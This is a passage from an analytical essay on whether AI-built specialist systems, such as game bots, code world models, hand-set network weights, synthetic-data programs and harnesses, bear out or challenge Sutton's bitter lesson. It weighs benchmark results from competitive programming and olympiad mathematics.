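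The number of practice games a model played against the seven strongest opponents was the best predictor of its score. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing them early, while their own bots were still losing. The weaker models rarely did. These games plausibly help because once a bot beats the demonstration bots every time, the model can't learn what to fix from more wins against them, but the report of a loss to Stardust might show that the army arrived too late.

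The evidence for that explanation is weak. There were only nine models, and a model that is better at programming might both choose stronger practice opponents and write a better bot regardless of practice. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37% while practising almost entirely against weaker opponents. McPheeters could test whether the practice itself matters by assigning opponents at random instead of letting the models choose.

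Results also varied between attempts by the same model. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst bots were 18 percentage points apart. The September version of *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) ran all the models in one shared harness at a lower reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 5.5 tied with GPT-6 Astra for first place. In October each model used its own company's harness, and Opus fell well behind. The scoring and reasoning settings changed too, so it's unclear how much the harness mattered.

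The human bots show how much carefully written rules can achieve, which fits the return reading, though they also suggest that such rules still take more than an hour to accumulate, even with cheap labour. The gains that seem to come from stronger builders and better feedback fit the compiled-output reading. But that reading also requires that a general process can make an equally good tool again, and no model came close to making a bot as good as Stardust. Neither result shows whether rules beat learning at StarCraft, because McPheeters did not include a trained neural network among the opponents.

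### When the model writes the game and search plays it

In an approach Murphy describes, a language model writes a simulator of the game, called a code world model, and a standard search algorithm uses the simulator to choose moves. Zhang and colleagues' agent could read such code, but here the model has to write it from game records and a description of the rules.

The simulator is a function $F$ that takes the current state of the game and an action and returns the next state:

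$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t).$$

Every recorded move becomes a test. If a record shows that placing an X in the centre of an empty noughts-and-crosses board produces a certain position, $F$ must produce the same one. When tests fail, the model repairs the code in a loop like the one in *AutoHarness*. At run time, Monte Carlo tree search tries out possible continuations in the simulator. The model can also write a function that estimates how good a position is, so the search doesn't have to play every continuation to the end. The system picks the best of several such functions in a tournament.

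Murphy compared this with Gemini choosing its own moves. For games with hidden information, the slides show three wins, one draw and one loss for the method when the training records included the hidden facts, such as the other player's cards. Without those facts, it had two wins and three draws or near-draws. Murphy argues that a language model choosing its own moves is slow and often plays poorly, especially in unfamiliar games with an opponent.

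Hidden information makes the simulator much harder to write. The model must also write code that guesses what happened out of sight, such as which cards the dealer gave out, and the system replays each guess to see whether it explains what the player saw. This check can still miss errors, for example if a game uses a four-sided die and the model writes a simulator with a six-sided one. The faulty simulator can reproduce every recorded roll, since it can also roll 1 to 4, but it gives each roll a probability of 1/6 instead of 1/4. After ten rolls, the record is about 58 times as probable under the correct simulator as under the faulty one, so a score based on probability can catch this mistake, which a pass-or-fail test would miss.

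Code world models fit the compiled-output reading better than the agents' chess engines do. The stored program contains the rules of a game but, apart from the optional scoring function, no guidance on how to win. AlphaZero was also given the rules, and it still counts as evidence for Sutton. The simulator is explicit domain knowledge, as a supporter of the return reading can point out, but it is very different from the diagnostic rules in PUFF.

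The method is limited by how well the builder can write the simulator, and extra search at run time can't fix an inaccurate one. Gin rummy was too hard for the model to simulate, and some games took hundreds of attempts when the model had no access to the hidden facts. For the more complicated games in TextArena, Murphy's group stopped trying to predict the whole next state and used only the kind of move checker found in *AutoHarness*.

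## Whether the builder itself runs on human knowledge

The compiled-output reading depends on the builder being a general learner. The chess engines that coding agents wrote give reason to question this. Eleven of them used the capture threshold given in the Chess Programming Wiki, and the agents surely didn't all discover it independently. Perhaps a builder is mostly a store of what people have already written. Its tools would then be an indirect form of knowledge engineering, in which people put knowledge into books, papers and wikis, training copies it into a model, and the model writes some of it out as rules.

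A defender can't answer this just by pointing out that nobody typed those rules into the model. A student who learns all of medicine from textbooks is still learning what other people discovered.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many people justify scaling up language models by citing Sutton's essay. Dwarkesh Patel raised this with Sutton in a September 2025 podcast interview (*Richard Sutton*). Sutton replied that the models clearly use massive computation, but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects them to reach the limits of the internet's text and then lose to systems that learn from their own experience. Language models would then be another example of the bitter lesson, as a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

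Sutton objects that a language model learns what a person would do in a situation, and doesn't learn by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. He also says it has no goal, and without a goal nothing makes one answer better than another. Patel answered that imitation could still be a good place to start, since a model that has read widely will get some problems right and can then improve through practice. Sutton granted that nothing in principle stops people from starting with human knowledge and adding a scalable method later. In practice, he said, people get locked into relying on human knowledge, and somebody with a more scalable method beats them. AlphaGo fits that pattern, since it learned partly from human games and AlphaZero, which didn't, was stronger.

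In August 2026 Sutton appeared on Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* with Javed, his former student and co-founder at Oak Lab. By then he was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they let people use far more computation than before, but the finite supply of human text will eventually limit them. One of the hosts asked whether labs could get past that limit with synthetic data, which a program or model generates. Sutton called this a big mistake, because any simulator that people write is tiny compared with the real world. Javed was more worried about labour, since somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good. He asked who would generate it if all the labs' engineers went on vacation.

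Sutton said on the podcast that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". He had already written in 2019 that using human knowledge and using computation need not conflict, but that they tend to because researchers have limited time and become committed to one approach.

His complaint about goals doesn't fit the builders of specialist systems very well. The agent that wrote flow controllers had a reward to increase and learned from its trials, which is close to how Sutton describes learning from experience. But it recorded the results in code and notes, and the model's weights didn't change. Javed accepts heavy training before release but objects to stopping the learning afterwards. By that standard, a builder learns during a task and then forgets, unless someone gives it the notes next time.

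Patel also asked Sutton a question close to the one about specialist systems. If general AI produces millions of artificial researchers, whose number grows as fast as computing power, might it make sense for them to go back to "good old-fashioned AI" and craft solutions by hand? Sutton was sceptical. He said that if general intelligence already exists, the problem is solved, and that if those researchers aren't superhuman, the knowledge they pass on won't be either. He added that the bitter lesson is only an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

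The first part of that answer doesn't settle much about specialist systems, because the goal there is a controller or game program that needs little compute, not another general intelligence. The second part is also doubtful for these systems. The game code in *AutoHarness* often outplayed the model that wrote it, so a builder can put more skill into a program than it shows when it acts directly.

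### Knowledge that enters through training data

Sutton's essay is about knowledge that researchers build into their systems. Anna Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that this leaves a giant loophole for knowledge in the training data. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs, practise wherever it is weak, and get information of uniform quality. But people have to write text before a language model can learn from it, so researchers have to use whatever exists. On Rogers's account, scaling up language models has therefore made them more dependent on human work. Synthetic text doesn't remove this dependence, because the model that generates it also learned from people.

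Researchers also choose data to serve particular goals, comparing mixtures of training text and keeping the one that does best on selected benchmarks. In Rogers's view, sampling hundreds of examples of each pattern has replaced the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand. Rogers also cites the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who argues that training models through practice currently takes more knowledge engineering than training them on text.

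Rogers cites FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, as one example. OpenAI had exclusive access to FrontierMath data when it obtained its results, and Rogers takes this as a sign that even a company with so much talent finds task-specific human knowledge the best strategy. The example has since weakened, as Rogers partly acknowledges, because Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better without such access.

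Andrew Ng writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that if a lab wants its model to handle a particular programming language, or a niche in healthcare or finance, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of data about it, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase it. Teaching a model to use a web browser can take even more work, because developers build many simulated environments where it practises a narrow set of tasks. Ng calls this piecemeal, and points out that a person generalises further from far less text and practice.

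Ng's account resembles PUFF, where engineers drew out one expert's rules and kept filling the gaps. But that work served only PUFF's lung diagnoses, while a lab that teaches a model to program can use it to build systems for thousands of jobs. Probably no one at OpenAI prepared data on how to calm waves in a falling liquid film. The people who taught GPT-5.5 to code still contributed to the controller that does this, but indirectly, as an engineer's teachers contribute to her later designs.

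Rogers also states a limit to the argument. Dependence on people is unavoidable when much of what a model has to represent is human knowledge, as in language, and it never ends because the world keeps changing. Rogers contrasts language with physics and abstract logic. A customer-service assistant has to know what people mean and want, but a wave controller doesn't. So it may be impossible to handle language without human knowledge, even if many specialist systems could do without it.

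### A language model that sets weights by hand

Training normally sets a neural network's weights. In weight-space programming, a language model sets them by reasoning about what each part of the network should compute. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) introduced the term with a series of experiments on GPT-6 Astra. In some of them, the model had to write game-playing networks from scratch.

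*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) sorts the results by how well the evidence supports them. On a simplified version of Breakout, Astra's network averaged 517.4 points, against 25.3 for a network that the MIT group had trained with PPO for 500 million steps. Astra's network nearly matched PPO on Asterix (53.2 against 55.2) and scored well below it on Seaquest (53.1 against 88.9). Astra also wrote a network for Go on a small board, which played against a trained network of the same size. Astra's network won only 26% to 43% of games when Astra couldn't run it while writing it, and 70% to 79% when Astra could run it 50 times on inputs of its choice. Neither side used search, and the MIT group did not test Astra's network against an established Go program.

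As Maier explains, Astra designed an algorithm and then compiled it into weights. In Breakout, the network calculates where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. In Go, it tracks liberties (the empty points next to a group of stones), groups that are one move from capture, and eyes (enclosed points that help a group survive). Go players teach these ideas to beginners. Maier would have liked to see the same rules written as ordinary code for comparison. The comparison is useful because the weights here are another language for writing rules, like the Rust and COBOL that agents used for chess engines.

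Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, ran a stricter experiment with Claude Fable 5.2. Claude had to write code that set all 5,994 weights of a network with a fixed design, so that the network could recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. Toumbourou banned fitting, regression and search, but allowed Claude to draw filters and templates from formulas or pen strokes. Claude had 50 attempts. After each one it saw the network's loss and accuracy on 10,000 training images and a table of which digits the network confused. It never saw the test images.

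Three runs reached 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% on the test. Toumbourou notes that Adam, a standard training algorithm, achieves about the same after 50 steps. But Adam normally runs for much longer, and trained networks passed 99% on MNIST in 1998, with more weights and six times as many training images.

The best run began at 71% accuracy, with detectors for lines at four angles combined into hand-drawn templates of the ten digits. Claude then added detectors for loops and corners, and accuracy had reached 83% by the 18th attempt. Toumbourou compares this with the field before deep learning, when designers crafted features by hand and trained only the last stage. The 1998 paper that introduced MNIST criticized this approach because designers had to repeat the work for every new problem.

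The rules partly forced the resemblance. They banned fitting and allowed drawing, so Claude could hardly have built anything except hand-made features. But nobody told it to look for loops, corners or the ends of strokes, and it probably got those ideas from human work on vision.

The final network drew partly on old ideas, but its later gains came from the images. Claude used 22 of the 50 attempts to take measurements, and accuracy rose to 89% when it rebuilt the classifier from those measurements on the 31st attempt. It was doing slowly, by reasoning, some of what a training algorithm does with arithmetic.

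Takehi and colleagues' most publicised experiment also depended on known ideas. Astra found that a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, kept getting stuck in repetitive reasoning. Astra edited 0.016% of the model's weights, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit removed that obstacle but added no mathematical ability. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) got the same effect with a standard optimisation method that changed an eighth as many weights and took a few minutes of computing. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argues that a smart human researcher could do all the tasks in the study. On this evidence, weight-space programming looks much more like skilled use of human techniques than discovery of new ones.

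### A search that couldn't see its task

Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) found the opposite in *PRECOCIAL*. They asked whether a language model could improve the programs that generate synthetic training data. A small network learns from a program's output before it sees any real examples, which should give it a head start. The output consists of abstract symbols, and a check rejects English words, so the program can't simply pass on facts.

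Claude Sonnet 4 rewrites the program, and the score for each version $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \mathcal{L}\big(D_{\text{val}},\ \theta(\pi, D_{\text{train}})\big).$$

Here $\theta(\pi, D_{\text{train}})$ is a network trained first on the program's output and then on real examples, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures its error on held-out examples. The search keeps a rewrite of the program if the network's error is no higher than the lowest so far, and otherwise goes back to the last version it kept. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve would train a new network for every candidate. Gu and colleagues save computation by continuing to train the same network and undoing the latest training whenever the search rejects a rewrite.

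After ten rounds, the best programs gave lower error than a hand-written one on four collections of text and code. They also helped networks solve more puzzles. In Blocksworld, with 9 to 12 blocks, networks solved 21.6% of the test problems on average after training on the optimised programs. The average was 5.3% with Claude's first program (written before any feedback), 1.9% with the hand-written program, and zero without synthetic data.

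Gu and colleagues then ran the Blocksworld search again, showing Claude only its own programs and their scores, with no examples of the task. Claude added 298 rules, none of which concerned planning. Yet the resulting networks solved 19.6% of the problems, about as many as before. When Claude could see the tasks, it wrote rules specific to them, such as one about pushing boxes for Sokoban, but the versions the search kept did not contain a significantly larger share of task-specific material than the ones it rejected.

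If the builder had relied on its domain knowledge, hiding the domain should have lowered performance. But the comparison is weak because each average comes from nine runs, and the runs that averaged 0.216 had a standard deviation of 0.254, since many networks solved nothing. A large difference could easily go unnoticed. Gu and colleagues also ran this test only on Blocksworld, with tiny networks, and the early advantage from synthetic data faded sooner in larger networks.

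Human knowledge also remained in the programs. Gu and colleagues' hand-written program has 28 rules from earlier research, covering patterns such as nested brackets, sorting and keeping track of a changing state. Claude saw a list of these kinds of rule at the start, and they still produced 43% to 74% of the data in the final programs. None of the rules is about stacking blocks, so people supplied general patterns useful for many kinds of sequence, and the search found which ones helped. Random edits to the programs did worse than Claude's on text and code, which suggests that Claude's judgment about what to try also mattered.

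PRECOCIAL also partly answers Javed's question about the engineers on vacation. Claude proposed the synthetic data, and the score determined which data was good. People still chose the task and supplied the real examples, but they didn't need to know what good synthetic data for Blocksworld would look like.

### Learning from people and going beyond them

A defender of the compiled-output reading can reply that learning from human text is still learning. Sutton's own examples support this. The speech systems he counts as winners learned from recordings of people talking, and the vision networks learned largely from photographs that people had labelled, yet he took their success as evidence for general methods. Language models use much more human-made data, but it is hard to see why the amount alone should turn learning into knowledge engineering.

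The reply is stronger if builders can produce things that no human source contains. Open problems in mathematics are the clearest test, because the training data has no solution to copy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve some that had been open for a long time. The model also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but that score is evidence of skill more than discovery, since the people who set those problems knew the answers. The open problems are better evidence, as are earlier results such as AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices. Those answers were not in existing human knowledge, although many of the techniques could have been.

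In response, Sutton told Patel on the podcast that mathematics is more like standard planning than like learning about the world, and that in mathematics, as in Go, we already know what each step does. A proof checker such as Lean shows exactly where a step leads, but nobody can look up what a customer or a worn motor will do next. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't show that a language model can learn an unfamiliar part of the world.

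That is a serious objection to treating language models as a complete theory of intelligence, which is what Sutton cares about. It is a weaker objection to the compiled-output reading, because most successful specialist systems so far come from games, simulators and planning problems, where the computer can work out the result of every step. Finding good answers under known rules is search, which Sutton also favours.

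### Three questions about knowledge

The claim that a system "runs on human knowledge" mixes up three questions: where its knowledge came from, who encoded it, and whether more computation improves the system. The answers can be quite different for the same system.

| System | Where the knowledge came from | Who encoded it | Does more computation improve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUFF | A lung physiologist | Engineers | Hardly, because better rules needed more of the physiologist's time |
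| AlphaZero | Its own games | A training algorithm | Yes |
| A large language model | Mostly human text, plus practice | A training algorithm | Yes, while useful text and practice tasks last |
| Claude's digit network | Older vision research and measurements of the images | A language model | It was still improving after 50 attempts |
| PRECOCIAL's programs | Published general patterns and test scores | A language model | Yes over ten rounds, with smaller gains towards the end |

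The bitter lesson is mainly about whether more computation improves a system. Sutton summed up his essay on the podcast by saying that researchers should focus on methods that scale with computation. When a host contrasted this with scaling with data, Sutton changed the contrast to human input. His 2019 design rule is closer to the question of who encoded the knowledge, but he gave a separate reason for it, that building in people's discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery can be done.

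For most of AI's history, who encoded a system's knowledge was a good predictor of whether more computation would help, because improving hand-written rules took more people. It is a poor predictor when an AI builds the system. Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* describes an extreme case, in which a language model wrote a program that fills tables in a smaller model with statistics from 31.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The tables take up more than 97% of the smaller model's storage, and ordinary training sets only the rest. The finished model predicted text better than one of the same size without the tables. All the knowledge in the tables is human and none of it was put there by training, but more text and computation would presumably still improve them.

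The source of knowledge matters to the bitter lesson only when it limits how far computation can go. Ng's description therefore threatens the compiled-output reading more than the wiki's threshold in the chess engines does. If every new skill needs another group of experts to prepare data and practice environments, human labour limits how fast builders improve, even if chips get cheaper. If models can prepare most of that material themselves, the human text they started from helps them begin but no longer limits their progress.

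Some evidence suggests that builders can use extra computation without new human material. Astra's Go network improved a great deal when the model could test it, and Claude's digit network kept improving until the attempts ran out. But these are gains within one task, from a model whose training had already finished. A lab could test the larger claim by freezing its supply of expert data and hand-built environments, adding computation, and checking whether each new model writes better tools than the last. If the tools stopped improving until the lab added new human material, the builder would have the weakness Sutton saw in expert systems, even though nobody wrote its rules by hand.

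## Whether specialist tools outlast the next general model

If Sutton's structural claim is right, engineered systems will lead for a while and then fall behind. Language models now improve so quickly that people can check this prediction within a year or two, sometimes within months.

A specialist tool can become obsolete because a newer tool replaces it, as happens with all software, or because a general model learns to do the job directly and nobody needs that kind of tool anymore. Only the second would repeat what happened to the hand-built Go programs. Harnesses are a good place to look for it, because people design most of them by hand and can swap the model inside one without changing the rest.

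### Harnesses that people design

The choice of harness seems to matter less than it did. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collects results on a standard test of fixing bugs in real software. Scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the harness, and from 73.2% to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Part of the narrowing could come from what people happened to test, since the older range covers six harnesses and the newer one covers only three, with two versions of Opus.

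Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, ran a more careful comparison on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. They kept the model, hardware and time limit the same and added common harness components one at a time. By far the largest gain came from letting the model read files and run code instead of asking it for a finished script. Four rules for choosing which earlier attempt to improve gave results too close to tell apart.

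They then tested Malena, a single long session with a few simple tools, against four published harnesses that other teams had built for this work. With the open-weight model GLM 5.2, Malena won a medal in 62.5% of the competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four. More organisation could also make results worse. On a smaller set of competitions, Malena's medal rate fell from 55.7% to 33.3% when three copies worked in parallel and sent each other messages. The copies had found a medal-winning entry in 53% of cases but often submitted a different one.

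Kaggle competitions are public, so the models may have seen solutions in training. Brilliantov and colleagues may also have tuned their own system better than the other four. On NatureBench, a newer set of open research tasks, Malena's lead over the best rival harness was small with GLM 5.2 and disappeared with Kimi K3. With a much weaker model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the older harnesses did slightly better than Malena on average.

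A harness gives a model access to files and tools, along with instructions for organising its work. In these experiments, the access helped a great deal and the instructions added little, at least for a strong model.

### SimpleEvol's two measures

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleEvol*, tried to put numbers on this trend. They studied frameworks like FunSearch, in which a language model writes and improves heuristics for optimisation problems. They define a framework's handcraftedness index as

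$$\mathrm{AHI} = M + K + \log_{10}(1 + Q).$$

Here $M$ is the number of parts of the framework that control where each candidate program goes, $K$ is the number of kinds of request sent to the model (such as "combine these two programs"), and $Q$ is the average number of calls to the model. The EoH framework has two such parts and four kinds of request, and it averages 828 calls, so its score is about 8.9.

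Their other measure, intelligence conversion efficiency (ICE), captures how much a framework gains from a better model. To calculate it, Zhu and colleagues took ten models' scores on four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, following instructions, mathematics and programming. They divided each score by that of the weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, and took the geometric mean. The resulting intelligence score $I(m)$ runs from 1 for GPT-4o-mini to 2.68 for GPT-5-mini. They then measured the average gap $\bar g$ between the best heuristic's solutions and a set of reference solutions, and defined performance as

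$$P = \frac{1}{\bar g + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Finally, they fitted a straight line for each framework,

$$P \approx \alpha\, I(m) + \beta.$$

The slope $\alpha$ is the framework's ICE. A steep slope means that better models lead to much better heuristics.

SimpleEvol is their own, deliberately simple framework. The model writes a heuristic, receives its score, running time and any errors, and then writes another. Every five rounds, it condenses the history into short notes. Each framework could test 820 heuristics per run.

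| Framework | Handcraftedness (AHI) | ICE, travelling salesman | ICE, vehicle routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 6.0 | 2.19 | 6.21 |
| FunSearch | 6.9 | 1.82 | 5.44 |
| EoH | 8.9 | 1.51 | 3.66 |
| ReEvo | 9.1 | 0.82 | 2.08 |
| MCTS-AHD | 10.2 | 0.75 | 1.54 |

The order is exactly reversed on both problems, so the more handcrafted a framework is, the less it gains from a better model. On a third problem, scheduling jobs on a line of machines, SimpleEvol again had the highest ICE. The order stayed the same when Zhu and colleagues used a different intelligence score.

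This is what Sutton would expect, but five frameworks are very few, and the same people designed the index and the framework that scored best on it. The index also hardly captures whatever makes ReEvo's ICE little more than half of EoH's. The two frameworks have the same $M$ and $K$, and although ReEvo makes over 50% more calls to the model, the logarithm reduces that to a difference of only 0.2 in the index.

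Defining performance as the reciprocal of the gap also favours frameworks that are already good. Suppose a better model halves the gap in two frameworks, from 20% to 10% in one and from 10% to 5% in the other. The first framework's $P$ rises from 5 to 10 and the second's from 10 to 20. The second's slope is twice as steep, although both gaps shrank by the same proportion. Some of SimpleEvol's high ICE may therefore reflect generally good heuristics rather than an unusual ability to benefit from stronger models.

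SimpleEvol's lead over FunSearch is also uncertain. When Zhu and colleagues repeatedly reweighted the ten models at random, SimpleEvol had the higher ICE in 85.5% of trials on the travelling salesman problem and 79.1% on vehicle routing. The evidence that it beats ReEvo and MCTS-AHD is much stronger, since it had the higher ICE in over 97% of trials in every comparison. The strongest model in the study, GPT-5-mini, dates from August 2025, so the fitted lines are not direct evidence about the models of late 2026.

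SimpleEvol also relies on human design. Its prompt includes instructions to record, reflect, compare and plan, which the index does not count. Its performance can depend on the details of that design. With GPT-4.1-nano, a weak model, removing the reminder of the best heuristic so far raised the gap on 50-city problems from 10.0% to 14.6%. Writing the notes every ten rounds instead of every five raised it from 10.0% to 12.9%.

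### What practitioners report

Software developer Stanislav Zmiev makes the argument more bluntly in a blog post, *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory* (2026), which lists popular ways of working with AI and the model that made each one unnecessary. OpenAI's o1 removed the need to tell a model to think step by step. GPT-5.4 could follow a long list of tasks without a separate planning mode or a loop that kept restarting it. Later, developers used a cheap model to do the work and the expensive Claude Fable 5 to make its decisions, until Opus 5.5 could make good decisions itself for much less money. In Zmiev's account, many of these workflows stayed popular, or only became popular, after the best models could do without them.

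The dates rest mostly on one developer's experience, though Zmiev also cites tests. In one, the programmer Dan Luu gave coding agents 26 sets of testing instructions, and agents with no extra instructions did well above average. Zmiev acknowledges that small models run on people's own computers still benefit from many of these workflows, and that some customised instructions and guardrails remain useful even for the best models.

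In *The Dot and the Swarm*, management researcher Ethan Mollick (2026) says he made a fairly large mistake in expecting that people would need to organise teams of agents as carefully as a company. His main example is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of agents solved it in 88 hours, exchanging about 2.7 million messages, with very little structure imposed from outside.

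OpenAI did give the agents some structure. It divided them into groups, moved effort from other problems to Navier–Stokes as the agents made progress, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. In Mollick's own trial, a request to brainstorm ideas for a blog post led Codex to start three agents, and a few sentences describing three teams led it to start thirteen. Mollick doesn't compare the quality of the results, so the trial shows that delegating takes little effort but not that the agents organised themselves well.

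### Why some harnesses may last

Other recent experiments do find a benefit from human design. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested a small procedure called stop-and-report with GPT-5.6 Sol. The procedure raised average scores on a set of mazes and on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, but had small, mixed effects on command-line tasks. The paper concludes that supplied procedures still matter for this model, even though gains from better models had often been larger in earlier work.

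*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that harnesses can change which tasks a model solves on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published research from its code. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 could each solve every task in at least one harness, but reaching that total would have required choosing the right harness for each task. Some of that apparent benefit could be luck, since more attempts give a model more chances to succeed. But the models also worked differently in different harnesses. Opus 4.5 read results from images at a rate of 3% in Claude Code and 62% in another harness, CORE-Agent.

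There is also a theoretical reason to expect some harnesses to survive. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model may be able to carry out every step of a harness and still be too small to represent the whole computation at once, much as a person who can add two digits may need paper to add two long numbers. In the experiments, a model could learn to imitate a simple harness without growing, but imitating a more complicated one could require a larger model. So a harness can give a model an ability it lacks, but the next, larger model may have that ability without the harness.

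### Competitive programming: o1-ioi and o3

The clearest case of a specialist losing to the next general model comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 with extra training on programming and a human-designed selection strategy. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the training and the strategy.

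For each subtask of an IOI problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. It also wrote test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of them. The system ranked the groups using a learned score, with penalties for programs that failed tests, and chose up to 50 programs per problem to submit. OpenAI tuned the penalties on earlier contests.

The result was 213 points out of 600, near the middle of the human field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned about 156, so the strategy helped, but a gold medal required about 360. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general model with more reinforcement learning. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation, which earned 395.64 points. Without being told to, o3 often checked a fast program by writing a slow, simple one and comparing their answers,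 which did part of the old strategy's job.

Ratings on the contest website Codeforces show how much each ingredient contributed:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2,214 |
| o3, early version | 2,724 |

The hand-designed strategy added about 400 points, and most of that came from its simplest rule. The next model, o3, beat the entire system by 510 points. The contest took place in September 2024 and OpenAI published o3's result in February 2025, so the specialist's lead lasted about five months at most.

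The model and the strategy both changed in this comparison. The results show that o3 could do without the strategy, but the strategy might still have improved its score. The o3 version tested on the IOI problems also had newer training data, although OpenAI checked that the problems weren't in it.

A few months later, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) applied the same strategy to a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, they generated large numbers of programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from each group in turn. This brought the model to gold-medal level on the 2025 contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) went further by combining specialised training data, reinforcement learning and a loop that refines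 the answers. Hand-designed methods evidently remain useful to people who can't use the strongest models, much as Zmiev found with workflows.

### Olympiad mathematics

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, announced in January 2024, handled only geometry. It used rules written by people to derive as many facts as possible from a diagram. When those facts didn't yield a proof, a small language model suggested an extra point or line. The system solved 25 of 30 past geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

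Later that year, its successor AlphaGeometry 2 and another specialist, AlphaProof, together scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 IMO problems, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof had been trained through reinforcement learning to prove statements in the formal language Lean. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

A year later, general models overtook both. OpenAI's experimental general-purpose reasoning model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 points at the 2025 IMO, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. The IMO certified Google's result, while former medallists graded OpenAI's.

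"General" needs qualification here. According to Google's statement, reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Gemini also received a curated collection of good solutions and some general hints for IMO problems. Models publicly available that summer did much worse. Those tested by *MathArena* (2025), a project that evaluates models on new competitions, all scored below 40%.

By 2026 such help mattered much less at the frontier. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model entered by the Chinese company RedNote earned the first perfect score. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four more systems. According to Das, as reported in InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot all scored a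 perfect 42, as did a system from Axiom Math, which specializes in mathematics. These scores were unofficial, but they suggest that the specialist no longer had an advantage on this exam.

Specialisation had no clear advantage further down either. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) combined a general Nemotron model with two versions trained for olympiad proofs. The system wrote, checked and refined many candidate proofs, and officially scored 30 points, just above the gold cutoff of 29. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports the same score for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general model, running in the company's coding agent. Cline arranged its own blind grading, and the models differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

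A harness could still raise scores on this exam. One harness, AutoFyn, starts each round of work in a fresh session, gives different jobs to different agents and tries to refute the proofs they write. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) compared it with the model makers' own coding agents. Every model that had room to improve scored higher with AutoFyn. The two set-ups differ in many ways, so it isn't clear which part of AutoFyn helped. A model that already gets full marks can't score higher, so only harder problems could show whether the strongest models still benefit from such a harness.

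General models have become better at finding proofs, but a strict, specialized proof checker is still useful because it doesn't make the same mistakes. In January 2026, for example, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote proofs for several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the company Harmonic's Aristotle system translated them into Lean for checking.

### Tools that AI systems build

Harnesses and tools written by AI face the same pressure, except that a better model can both do the job directly and write a better tool.

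*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested whether strong models could build harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, on tasks about what people know and believe. All 72 harnesses raised its score, by an average of 0.275, and the best raised it from 0.489 to 0.912. A harness based on human ideas about such tasks reached 0.939. The study describes a capable builder as a "compiler of task competence", which is close to the compiled-output reading. But stronger models gained less from the harnesses, which could make them get questions wrong that they would otherwise have answered correctly.

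This suggests that AI-built harnesses, like human-built ones, become obsolete quickly because they correct mistakes that the next model makes less often. Tools that replace the model at run time are less likely to become obsolete this way, because their results don't depend on the current model's mistakes. The game code in *AutoHarness*, for example, will play as well next year as it does now.

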